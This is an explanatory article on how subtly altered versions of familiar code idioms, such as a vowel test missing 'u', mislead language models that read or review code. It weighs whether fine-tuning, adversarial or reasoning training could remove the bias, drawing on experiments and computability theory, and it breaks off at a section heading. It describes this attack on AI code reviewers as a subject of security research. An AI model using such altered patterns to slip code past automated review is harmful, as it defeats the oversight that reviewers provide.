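# Whether training can remove the biases that let deceptive code mislead language models

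## What the bias is and what it would mean to remove it

Abstraction bias is the tendency of a large language model to interpret familiar-looking code by what such code usually does, rather than by what its lines actually do. Software teams use these models, which learn from huge collections of text and source code, to write code and, increasingly, to read it. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025) named the bias and showed that an attacker can exploit it. This raises the questions of whether further training can remove the bias and whether an attacker could still find new ways to mislead a model without it.

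### A vowel test with a missing letter

One of their examples is a short Python function that is meant to tell vowels from other characters:

```
def is_vowel(c):
    return c in "aeioAEIOU"
```

The word `in` checks whether the character `c` occurs anywhere in the string on the right, which contains a, e, i, o, A, E, I, O and U. The function returns True for 'a' but False for 'u', because the string has only the capital U, which is a different character. Programmers normally write this test with all ten letters, "aeiouAEIOU". A model that recognises the idiom answers True for 'u', which would be right for almost any other vowel test. The two versions disagree on only that one letter out of the 52 capital and small letters of English.

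The ten-letter test is a familiar pattern, meaning a common function or idiom that appeared many times in the model's training data. The nine-letter test is an altered pattern, meaning a familiar pattern with a small edit that changes its output. Bernstein and colleagues use a narrower term, "deception pattern", which depends on the model as well as the code. If P is the familiar function, P′ is the edited one, exec is what the code does when it runs, and f is what the model takes it to do, then P′ is a deception pattern for that model when exec(P′) ≠ exec(P) but f(P′) ≈ f(P). Training can't change the fact that the nine-letter test is an altered pattern, but it might stop the test from deceiving the model. A familiar pattern attack is the deliberate use of altered patterns to make a model misread a program.

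The error persists when random strings replace all the names, including the function's name, `is_vowel`, so the cue must lie largely in the structure of the code. Abstraction bias is therefore a kind of structural bias, in which the form of the input, rather than its names or comments, systematically skews a model's judgement. A model that rated long functions as buggier than short ones, whatever they did, would have a different structural bias.

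According to Bernstein and colleagues, the model matches the code to a remembered summary of what such code does instead of working through the line. This explanation is a hypothesis, because they inferred it from the wrong answers of commercial models whose inner workings they could not inspect. The shortcut is also useful, since most vowel tests do test for vowels and a model that had to rediscover this every time would read code poorly. Removing the bias therefore means that the model still remembers the idiom but answers according to the string in the code when the two disagree.

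Such misreadings matter because models now review code, summarise it and scan it for vulnerabilities, often with little human checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reverts did not become more common, though a count of reverts would miss defects that nobody noticed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub had no recorded review, though someone may have looked at them without leaving a record. AI tools were the only reviewers of 59% of the rest. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale*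 (2026) describes a system of AI reviewers, run on tens of thousands of proposed changes at the company, that approves clean code and blocks changes with serious problems. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of repositories that merged all their agent-written pull requests without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

### Where training could act

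In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text, across an enormous body of writing and code. A vowel test becomes familiar to the model during this stage. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), a study of what code models memorise, found that they retain frequent snippets more readily than rare ones, and simple snippets more readily than complex ones. That fits the account above, although reciting a snippet is different from misjudging an edited copy of it. Developers could try to thin out the familiar patterns before pretraining. Bernstein and colleagues doubt that this would work, because programmers can write one algorithm in countless ways and a filter would have to recognise all of them as equivalent. They add that many of these patterns are too central to programming to leave out.

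Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Here a developer could pair the nine-letter test, with the answer False, with the ten-letter test, with the answer True, so that the tests differ only in the contents of the string.

Data augmentation adds modified copies of training examples so that the model learns to handle the modification. If the copies rename a function and keep the answer, the model learns that names don't matter, whereas if they drop a letter and change the answer, it learns that individual letters matter. Only the second kind of augmentation bears directly on abstraction bias.

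Adversarial training uses inputs found by searching for ones the model gets wrong. For this bias, it would mean finding altered patterns that the current model misreads, training on them with the correct answers, and then searching again, since the updated model may fail on others. The training set can only include the kinds of alteration that the search tries. If the search always deletes a character from a string, for example, the training set will contain no reversed comparisons.

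Reasoning training produces a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This training changes how the model works through a problem more than which examples it has learned. A model that lists the nine characters and compares each with 'u' will arrive at False. But if the model begins by stating that the function checks for vowels, it has made the error before checking any characters, and further steps may only elaborate on it.

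### Ignoring too little and ignoring too much

Suppose someone reorders the string in the correct vowel test to "AEIOUaeiou". The test still gives the same result for any single character because the string contains the same ten letters. This is a meaning-preserving rewrite, a change to code that leaves its behaviour the same. Renaming a variable is another. Deleting the 'u' is a meaning-changing edit, one that alters the code's behaviour, however small it looks. A good reader of code gives the same answers after the reordering, but a different answer for 'u' after the deletion.

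Most research on robustness deals with models whose answers change when something irrelevant in the input changes. The remedy is to train the model until such changes no longer affect its answer. Abstraction bias is the opposite failure, in which the model ignores a change that matters. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues drew this distinction for image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They found the classifiers both too sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task and too invariant to relevant ones.

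Training a model to ignore superficial edits to code can also make it ignore edits that matter. Training on rewrites rewards the model for giving the same answer before and after an edit, but that reward doesn't distinguish the edits that should change the answer. Deleting one letter can change what a program does, even though it looks like a smaller edit than reordering ten. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defences against excessive sensitivity made image models less accurate on images whose true class had changed. Images and program text differ enough that this result suggests a similar risk for code models but doesn't establish it.

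Current code models show signs of both failures even without an attacker. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write tests for Java and Python programs. Each test runs the program on an input and compares the output with the model's prediction. The researchers kept only programs that passed every test, edited them, and asked for new tests in a fresh session where the model saw only the edited version. Of the new tests, 66.5% passed after meaning-changing edits, which touched one line on average, and 78.9% passed after meaning-preserving rewrites.

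When an edit changed a program's meaning, almost all the failed tests matched the original program rather than the edited one the models were given. In one program, the edit made a loop read n − 1 strings instead of n, and the model wrote a test that expected a count of 10 where the edited program printed 9. Across the experiment, 23,977 tests failed on programs with such edits, and 23,737 of them passed on the original program while running the part that the edit had changed.

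Chance could explain some of the drop after rewrites, because the selection kept programs on which a model had once done perfectly, and a second attempt might have gone worse even without an edit. It explains little of the pattern after meaning-changing edits, since a bad test would tend to fail on the original program too. A more serious doubt is that a model might detect the shorter loop, treat it as a mistake, and write the test for the program the author seemed to have intended. Asking what a given piece of code returns, as in the vowel example, makes that less likely.

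### Three claims about a trained model

A developer might fine-tune a model on a set of altered patterns, including the vowel test, and announce that the model now resists deceptive code. People often conflate three different claims in such an announcement.

In the most modest sense, removing the bias means that the model makes fewer mistakes on known altered patterns. For example, when asked about 'u', it now answers False. But it may have learned only to associate the string "aeioAEIOU" with that answer, and testing it on patterns from the training set could not reveal this.

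A larger claim is that the bias itself has weakened, so that the model also makes fewer errors on altered patterns it has not seen, such as a leap-year function that omits the rule about centuries. To support this claim, the developer has to test the model on functions, and preferably kinds of edit, that the training left out. The test also has to include unaltered familiar patterns, because a model could exchange one bias for another by learning to treat every well-known function as altered. It would then score well on altered patterns but answer False for 'u' even when the string was complete. This would show up in its clean accuracy (its accuracy on ordinary, unaltered inputs), provided that those inputs include enough familiar functions.

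The most demanding claim is that the model has adversarial robustness, which means that it withstands adaptive attacks. In an adaptive attack, someone searches for new inputs that the defended model gets wrong, instead of reusing the ones that worked on the undefended model. A low error rate on unseen patterns does not establish adversarial robustness, because an attacker needs the model to fail only once. Suppose training has reduced the error rate on unseen altered patterns to 1%. Someone who tries 300 of them, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one that works. An attacker who learns from failed attempts should need fewer tries, and can reuse whatever works until the developer retrains the model.

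The term "adaptive adversary" can mislead here. Bernstein and colleagues use it for a user of the model who knows about the bias and warns the model of it in the prompt. In their test, the warning made almost no difference, which is a good reason to try training instead. But the test did not measure how a trained model would fare against a new search.

How much robustness a user needs depends on where the altered code comes from. A reviewing model with a weaker bias would catch more accidental slips, such as a programmer leaving out the 'u', even if a determined attacker could still get past it. A good score on a fixed list of altered patterns offers little assurance for a model that screens contributions from strangers, because they can look for a pattern that is not on the list.

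## How the bias has been measured

Bernstein and colleagues made the most direct measurements of abstraction bias, which they released in August 2025 and presented at NDSS 2026, a computer security conference. They asked language models to predict what short programs would output, then ran the programs to check the answers.

### Three versions of each program

The test set consisted of 50 Python functions, all written by language models, for jobs such as validating data, processing text and doing arithmetic. The researchers dropped any program that the tested models got right less than 65% of the time, so the results apply to code that the models could normally read.

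Bernstein and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on each program alone, with a familiar pattern added, and with an altered copy of that pattern added. In the last two versions, the right answer depended on what the added function returned. They combined each of ten altered patterns with all 50 programs and asked every question ten times, because a model's answers can vary between runs. This gave 5,000 answers per model on the altered version.

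A model's score on one program is the share of the n = 10 runs in which its answer matches the real output:

score(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[fᵢ(x) = exec(x)]

Here fᵢ(x) is the answer on run i, exec(x) is the program's actual output, and the bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The models could write out reasoning first, so a separate language model extracted the final answer. The table gives the average scores from this test and from a later one in which the prompt warned the models about altered patterns.

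| Model | Program alone | Familiar pattern added | Altered pattern added | Altered pattern added, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 93.5% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 77.2% | 17.1% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2% | 88.2% | 24.1% | 27.0% |
| Average | 89.1% | 86.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The version with the familiar pattern is the control. It is used to check whether accuracy drops because the program is longer, because it has one more function to work through, or because the models don't know how to sort a list or find a prime number. The control has the same extra length and the same kind of function as the altered program, but no edit. Average accuracy fell by only 2.8 points when the researchers added the familiar pattern and by another 69.6 points when they altered it, so the edit caused nearly all of the drop from 89.1% to 16.7%.

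The scores also suggest that the models usually chose the familiar result over the altered one. A model that picked between the two at random would be right about half the time, but even Gemini, which scored best, was right in only 24.1% of its answers.

In one of the paper's examples, a familiar function finds the nth prime number and returns 11 for the fifth prime. An altered copy subtracts 1 at the end and returns 10. A model that answers 11 both times, without analyzing the function's body, is right about the familiar version and wrong about the altered one. A high score on the control therefore shows that the model can predict what such functions return, but not that it can trace the code line by line.

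With the prime function this hardly matters, since any of these models can subtract 1 from 11. But an edit inside a loop may change the result in a way that takes many steps to work out, and a model that can't carry out those steps might fall back on what it has memorized. To separate the two cases, the experiment would have needed an unfamiliar function that takes the same amount of calculation. If models also failed on that function, part of the problem would be a lack of skill at tracing code. The difference matters for training, because teaching a model a skill it lacks is different from getting it to use one it already has.

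### Names, languages and tasks

Using random names in the added pattern changes how many errors the models make but does not eliminate them. Bernstein and colleagues write that the "attack success rate" rose from 11.7% to 18.9%, but these figures make sense only as the models' accuracy. The paper defines its success rate as the share of correct answers, and an attack that worked 11.7% of the time would contradict the main experiment, where the models got about five in six answers wrong. In their conference slides, they also label the corresponding 16.7% in the warning test as "detection".

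On this reading, random names made the models slightly better on altered patterns and slightly worse on familiar ones, where accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.6%. Both changes would follow if the original names had been helping the models recall the usual behaviour, which is wrong for altered patterns. The accuracy gap between familiar and altered patterns shrank from 83.5 points to 68.7, so the names accounted for a little under a fifth of it, and training a model to distrust names could remove at most that part.

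The researchers then translated the altered patterns by hand into C, Rust and Go. They used the normal idioms of each language, so a Python check for whether a string contains a character might become a character array or a switch statement. The models still misread them:

| Language | Program alone | Familiar pattern added | Altered pattern added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 89.1% | 86.3% | 16.7% |
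| C | 70.9% | 79.5% | 24.6% |
| Rust | 77.7% | 78.9% | 19.3% |
| Go | 85.1% | 79.0% | 21.8% |

In C, the models did better with a familiar pattern added than on the program alone. Most of the improvement came from Claude, which went from 62.0% to 80.3%. There is no obvious reason why a longer program should be easier to read, so differences of several points in these tables probably mean little. The gap between familiar and altered patterns is at least 54 points in every language, which is far too large to dismiss in the same way.

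Translation changes almost all of a function's text but keeps its algorithm, so the models can't be reacting only to strings they memorised from Python files. Making a model forget specific snippets would therefore probably not be enough to remove the bias. For the same reason, a correction learned in Python might carry over to Go, although these experiments did not test that.

Predicting an exact output is a rather artificial task, and Bernstein and colleagues also tried two that are closer to ordinary use. In one, the models had to rewrite the 50 programs in a different style without changing what they did. They succeeded 84.3% of the time when the program contained a familiar pattern and 49.7% when the pattern was altered. GPT-4o was the worst of the three models at predicting outputs but the best at rewriting, with 71.9% against Claude's 31.5%. This may be because a model can copy a line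 faithfully without understanding it. In the other task, the models read the source of a web page and summarised the text that a visitor would see. Accuracy fell from 65.5% with familiar patterns to 12.0% with altered ones, though the task was fairly hard even with familiar patterns.

### Warning the model

Bernstein and colleagues found that putting a detailed warning before every question did not change the models' average accuracy on altered patterns, which was 16.7% with or without it. Gemini gained 2.9 points, while Claude and GPT-4o lost 2.3 and 0.6. The warning explained that familiar-looking code might contain a deliberate change, described how such changes mislead models, gave an example with a subtle bug, and told the model to check the logic instead of relying on the code's general shape. It should have helped if the models could read the altered lines but had no reason to look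 closely.

With the warning, the models' average accuracy on familiar patterns rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%, so they were not treating every familiar function as altered.

Instructions also failed against a different bias. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied how information around a piece of code, such as a note on who wrote it, sways a model checking the code for vulnerabilities. An attacker could still exploit this bias when the prompt included standard defences, such as asking the model to ignore everything except the code. The cue in these experiments lies outside the code, so the result doesn't bear directly on abstraction bias.

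Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the bias is built into the model and is more than a failure to follow instructions. That is reasonable, but telling a model to trace the altered code would also have failed if the model couldn't do it. They tested one warning on three models, and a prompt that made the model write down each variable's value after each line might have worked better. The result also doesn't suggest that fine-tuning would fail, because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and a prompt doesn't.

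### How the choice of patterns affects the numbers

The researchers picked the ten altered patterns because GPT-4o misread them, so the 16.7% doesn't show that language models miss five out of six small bugs in general. A separate count gives some idea of how selective this was. In 1,000 attempts, each with a single edit to a familiar function, Bernstein and colleagues got 81 patterns that reliably misled the model when they used textbook algorithms, and 88 when they used functions like those in real codebases.

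More than nine attempts in ten produced nothing usable. Some of these would have failed for reasons other than GPT-4o reading the altered function correctly, such as an edit that broke the function or left its output unchanged. The share of genuine alterations that misled the model must therefore have been higher than 8 or 9%, but the paper's figures don't show how much higher.

The test-generation experiment by Haroon and colleagues is a better guide to a rate closer to everyday use, because they did not choose their edits for how well they mislead models. About a third of the new tests failed after edits that changed the code's meaning. That is much less dramatic than a fall to 16.7%, though the models were newer and the task was different.

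Selection is less of a worry when comparing the three models. Claude and Gemini played no part in choosing the patterns, yet they scored only 17.1% and 24.1%. GPT-4o probably scored lower partly because the patterns were chosen based on its own mistakes, but the other two models' errors show that the patterns don't depend on a quirk of one model. In their slides, Bernstein and colleagues attribute the shared errors to similarities in the companies' pretraining data. This is plausible, but the companies don't publish that data in enough detail for outsiders to check.

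Another weakness is that all 5,000 answers per model depend on the same ten altered patterns, and a different ten could have given a noticeably different average. Asking each question ten times gives a better estimate of how a model handles that question, and the results across 50 programs show that the surrounding code makes little difference, but neither shows how the model would handle other patterns.

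New altered patterns that misled the model kept turning up at a steady rate throughout the 1,000 attempts. If only a few dozen existed, a developer could collect them all and teach the model the right answers. The steady rate suggests that there are far more, so training would have to change how the model reads familiar code in general.

Some familiar functions also mislead models much more easily than others. Bernstein and colleagues found that functions that test for primes or vowels were highly vulnerable, while functions that approximate π often resisted, and they don't know why. They suspect that vulnerability depends on how confidently the model identifies the function, not on how simple its code is. Another possible explanation is that the result of a π approximation depends on how many terms the code adds up, so a model has to look at the details instead of relying on a remembered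 answer. Either way, developers can't yet predict which functions a training set most needs to include.

The three models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail on the same patterns. The same researchers later found the problem in reasoning models and coding agents too, but many of the original patterns no longer misled the reasoning models.

None of these experiments tested whether training helps. The August 2025 paper includes no fine-tuning or data augmentation, and the NDSS 2026 abstract by Bernstein and colleagues mentions neither. The only remedy they recommend in their slides is to run the code and see what it does. They suggest doing this only for critical tasks and untrusted code, since running everything would be slow, expensive, and sometimes impossible.

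### Solving problems from fragments

Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency in models that write code. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, they added noise to, or redacted parts of, problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. Every model they tested could still solve some tasks after the text had become unintelligible to a human reader and had lost key instructions. The researchers call this eager pattern matching.

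A model that solves a problem without its key instructions is probably recalling the missing parts from memory. Sendyka and colleagues have good evidence for this, because the effect did not appear on tasks published after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. They take this as a strong sign of memorisation or overfitting, which is learning the training examples too closely. Newer problems could also differ from older ones in difficulty or style, but the comparison still tests whether a model behaves differently with material it can't have seen, which the experiments on altered patterns did not.

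When a problem is damaged, filling in the missing information from memory is helpful, or at least harmless. But an altered function contains all the information needed for the right answer, and the model goes wrong because it relies on memorized code instead. In both tasks, a partial match with something familiar seems to be enough for the model to supply the rest.

### Whether removing duplicates would help

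Deduplication, which removes repeated material from a training set, is one way to reduce familiar patterns before pretraining. Bernstein and colleagues object that one algorithm can take countless forms. They also allege circularity and make a claim about evidence.

The objection about countless forms is sound, because deduplication tools mostly compare text or structure. Allamanis (2018) showed that duplicated code affects machine learning models of code and released a tool that finds near-duplicate files in C#, Java, Python and JavaScript. Such a tool can catch a file copied from one project to another, but it would not catch thousands of vowel tests that different people wrote independently, each in an otherwise unique file.

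Bernstein and colleagues also argue that the problem is circular, because a filter that could tell when two differently written functions do the same thing would need a deep understanding of code, and a model with that understanding would not have the bias. This is less convincing. To thin out vowel tests, a filter only has to recognise that something looks like a vowel test, which a model with abstraction bias does well. It would fail to separate the altered tests from the normal ones, but that hardly matters if the aim is to remove most of both. A developer could also run functions on sample inputs and group those with matching outputs, which requires no understanding of the code but would take a lot of computation for a large training set.

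The remaining claim is that deduplication, which removes common patterns from the training data, makes models generalise worse without reducing the bias much. Testing this would require training two models on the same data, with the patterns removed for only one of them. Bernstein and colleagues did not do this and instead cite a 2025 study, *The Code Barrier*. Elsewhere in their paper, they cite the same study as showing that models with good benchmark scores fail when they have to verify slightly altered code. A result about how finished models read code can't show what would have happened with different training data, so the citation is weak support for the claim.

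The results on damaged problems even give some reason to think the opposite. The models did not show eager pattern matching on tasks they could not have seen in training, so exposure does seem to matter. But keeping one programming exercise out of a training set is much easier than making a basic idiom rare. Deduplication normally leaves one copy of each item, so many differently written vowel tests would remain.

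A better reason for doubt is that removing enough training examples to weaken the bias would probably also make the model worse at reading and writing ordinary code, because the shortcut usually gives the right answer. Adding examples in which small edits change the answer could in principle avoid this trade-off, because the familiar examples would stay in place.

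## What theory says training can and cannot achieve

Adding training examples in which small edits change the answer would help only if the model learned to read the edits, and it might learn something else. Theory can narrow the possibilities before anyone trains a model. The relevant results come from computability theory, proofs about what language models can compute, and research on image classifiers. Most are older than the discovery of abstraction bias, so applying them to it takes some interpretation.

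### The limits of any reader

A property of a program's behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. According to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property. One such property is returning True for exactly the ten vowel letters. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the letter u, which a simple search can check.

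To see why the theorem holds, suppose someone had a procedure that always recognised correct vowel tests. Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and write this function:

```
def t(c):
    a(i)
    return c in "aeiouAEIOU"
```

The function `t` runs `a` on `i`, discards the result and then performs the ordinary vowel test. It is a correct vowel test if `a` stops, but it never returns an answer if `a` runs forever. A perfect recogniser of vowel tests could therefore be used to determine whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, so no such recogniser can exist.

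A language model is also a procedure, because it computes its answer from the program and a fixed set of parameters. Training changes the parameters, but the theorem still applies. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) applies the theorem to automated code review and concludes that such review can never give total guarantees. Strictly speaking, the theorem requires that programs can be of any length. A real model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it can read only finitely many programs. A table of the right answers for all of them therefore exists in principle, though nobody could compile it.

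The theorem matters much less for short functions with fixed inputs. Anyone can find out what the nine-letter vowel test returns for 'u' by comparing 'u' with nine characters, and can check all 52 upper- and lowercase English letters the same way. Any program that stops after a manageable number of steps can likewise be checked by following it to the end. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes more generally that complete verification is possible for restricted classes of questions but not for arbitrary ones. In the output-prediction experiments by Bernstein and colleagues, every program produced a result, which the researchers used as the correct answer, so undecidability explains none of the models' mistakes there.

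Reviewers often want to know whether a function is right for every input. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on all inputs, but those pairs include many programs that nobody would write. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for verification tools. The models had to decide whether each program stops on all inputs, and could answer "unknown". A right answer earned at most 2 points, while a wrong one lost 16 or 32. The researchers sampled ten answers for each program and counted any disagreement as "unknown". GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third in the competition. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 546.

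When a program could run forever, the models also had to describe an endless run in a form that a separate tool could check. GPT-5 gave a valid description for only 41.4% of the non-stopping programs it identified correctly. Most of the rejected descriptions had the right format but the wrong content. A model can evidently reach the right verdict without being able to describe the execution correctly, so a high score after training would not prove that a model traces code. Performance also got worse as the programs got longer.

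Rice's theorem implies that an idealised model that always gives an answer must misread some programs. But it gives no reason to think those programs are short or look familiar, or that an attacker could find them. Training might still make a model reliable on functions like the vowel test.

### What a model can work out before it writes

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most of today's language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel but needs the previous layer's output first. A model with 50 layers therefore performs about 50 sequential steps before it produces a token, whether the loop it is reading runs ten times or ten thousand. If it has to answer immediately, it can't follow a long loop one iteration at a time and has to compute the result in fewer steps.

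Such routes exist for many computations. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied simple machines that have a finite number of states and read symbols one at a time. Each new state q depends only on the previous state and the current symbol σ, according to a fixed rule δ:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

A loop that flips a flag whenever it meets a 1 in a list has two states. Running the loop directly takes T steps for a list of T symbols, but a network could instead count all the 1s in parallel and check whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it gives the correct states for every input of length T and its number of layers grows more slowly than T, written o(T).

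They proved that transformers can simulate any such machine with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of T. For a large class of machines, including the flag, a fixed number of layers is enough, whatever the value of T. For the others, no fixed number is enough for long inputs, given reasonable limits on width and numerical precision. An example is a loop that keeps rearranging five objects and has to report their final order.

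The negative result assumes that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which is widely believed but unproven. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates can solve, where some gates can take a majority vote. In NC¹, each gate has only two inputs, but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

In theory these shortcuts are exact, unlike the one behind abstraction bias, but the versions that networks learn from examples can be inexact too. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. But on the flag task, accuracy fell on longer sequences and on sequences where the share of 1s was far from the 50% in the training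 data. The network probably counted the 1s and had not learned how to handle totals it had rarely seen. Fine-tuning on altered patterns could similarly produce a model that is nearly perfect on patterns like those in its training set and poor on others.

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by training transformers to output the intermediate states and to favour recent tokens. These networks learned the step-by-step method and stayed perfectly accurate on the same tests.

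Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such writing adds in general. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) intermediate tokens for an input of length n. Then:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME and SPACE are the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within about that many steps or that much memory. The left half means that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. The consequences depend on how quickly the number of tokens grows:

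| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | Any finite-state machine, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Only the left half of the formula assumes a slightly idealised transformer, with simplified attention and adjusted normalisation. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results still place transformers that write no intermediate steps inside TC⁰, while transformers with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result for models with finite numerical precision, which is closer to how real hardware works.

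Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters but not its number of layers. If the conjecture is true, no training set can make a model that answers immediately give correct answers on every length of a computation outside TC⁰. Reasoning training can remove this obstacle because the model learns to write out steps. However, the proofs only establish that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. They also don't establish whether the model would use its written steps to trace the code or to elaborate on what the familiar function does. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical for a large model.

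Limited depth also explains little about the vowel test. A transformer can compare one letter with nine others in parallel, so the test doesn't require a long chain of steps. And the models that Bernstein and colleagues tested could write out their reasoning before answering. Depth may matter for edits inside long loops, but something else must make models overlook a missing letter.

### How the usual robustness training can backfire

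The difference between ignoring too little and ignoring too much has a formal version. Let D(x) be the class that a model assigns to an input x, let o(x) be the true class, and suppose the model is right about x. In the terms that Jacobsen and colleagues introduced, a changed input x* can expose two kinds of error:

- Sensitivity: o(x*) = o(x), but D(x*) ≠ D(x).
- Invariance: o(x*) ≠ o(x), but D(x*) = D(x).

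For code, the true answer is the result of running the program. When an altered pattern such as the nine-letter vowel test deceives a model, the model makes an invariance error, meaning that the true answer changes but the model's answer stays the same.

However, Jacobsen and colleagues showed that the same input can be a sensitivity error relative to one original and an invariance error relative to another. In a familiar pattern attack, the program as a whole keeps its original behaviour, so the model's changed answer is a sensitivity error relative to the original program and an invariance error relative to the familiar function. Training a model to give the same answer before and after such a change would reward the right answer, but the model could also get that answer by ignoring the added function.

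The standard defence for image classifiers trains the model to give the same answer under all small changes to an input. Developers choose a way to measure distance between inputs and a limit ε, then minimise the robust error, which is the share of inputs for which some change of size ε or less makes the model's answer differ from the original label. This is sound if changes that small never alter the true class. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned with the task if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. If the measure isn't aligned, no ε prevents both errors, which are changing the answer when the true class stays the same and keeping the answer when the true class changes.

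Edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions between two pieces of code, but the vowel test shows that it isn't aligned with what the code does. Deleting the 'u' from "aeiouAEIOU" changes the result for 'u' and has a distance of 1, while reordering the string to "AEIOUaeiou" leaves the result for every letter the same and has a distance of 10. A developer who wants the model to be stable under the reordering has to set ε to at least 10, which also covers the deletion. Training would then teach the model to answer True for 'u' even after the letter is gone. With ε below 1, training would cover no edits at all.

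Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They changed images until people read a different digit, then checked whether models also gave the new digit. When the successful changes affected about 26 of an image's 784 pixels on average, an undefended model matched the new human reading 80% of the time. Five defended models matched it only 27% to 58% of the time, although two of the defences target other kinds of change. In separate experiments, training against larger changes made the models worse at detecting that the digit had changed.

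Even a model with a mathematical guarantee can be wrong when a change to an image alters its correct label. One defence came with a proof that it would classify at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 in the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof was valid, but it relied on the assumption that such changes never alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues changed 100 images within that limit. The model gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with human readings on only 63%. On 50 images they edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

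An aligned distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new input by its nearest labelled example. Together with Rice's theorem, this means that no computable distance can be aligned with a non-trivial property of behaviour across all programs.

Developers of code models can choose edits that are sure to preserve meaning, such as consistently renaming a local variable, instead of relying on a distance between inputs. For short functions, they can also run the edited code to get the right answer, whereas Tramèr and colleagues needed 40 people to label their images. The formal tradeoff therefore doesn't rule out a code model that ignores renamings and notices missing letters.

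A model trained only on meaning-preserving rewrites still risks learning to ignore all small edits. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem when they used data augmentation to teach models to ignore slight rotations and shifts. These models agreed with people more often than other defended models, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

Text is closer to code than images are, because any edit to a text is visible. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that two different sequences of text are never indistinguishable, so a definition based on invisible changes doesn't carry over. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) observes that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and calls models overstable when they fail to notice. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and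 Evans, 2022) found the tradeoff in language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or paraphrases it. Standard adversarial training could make these models more vulnerable to small edits that changed the right answer. The paper proposed training on both edits that change the answer and edits that don't, using a contrastive method, which teaches a model which examples belong together and which don't.

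Research on code models often tests only whether performance holds up when code is rewritten without changing its meaning. *LLMxCPG* (2025), which presents a system for finding vulnerabilities, defines robustness this way, and *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) trains models for this kind of stability. Such training addresses a real problem, since *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) reports large drops in accuracy after these rewrites, even for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. But a model can pass every test of this kind and still miss every change to a pattern that alters what the code does.

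### Why a nearly reliable shortcut survives

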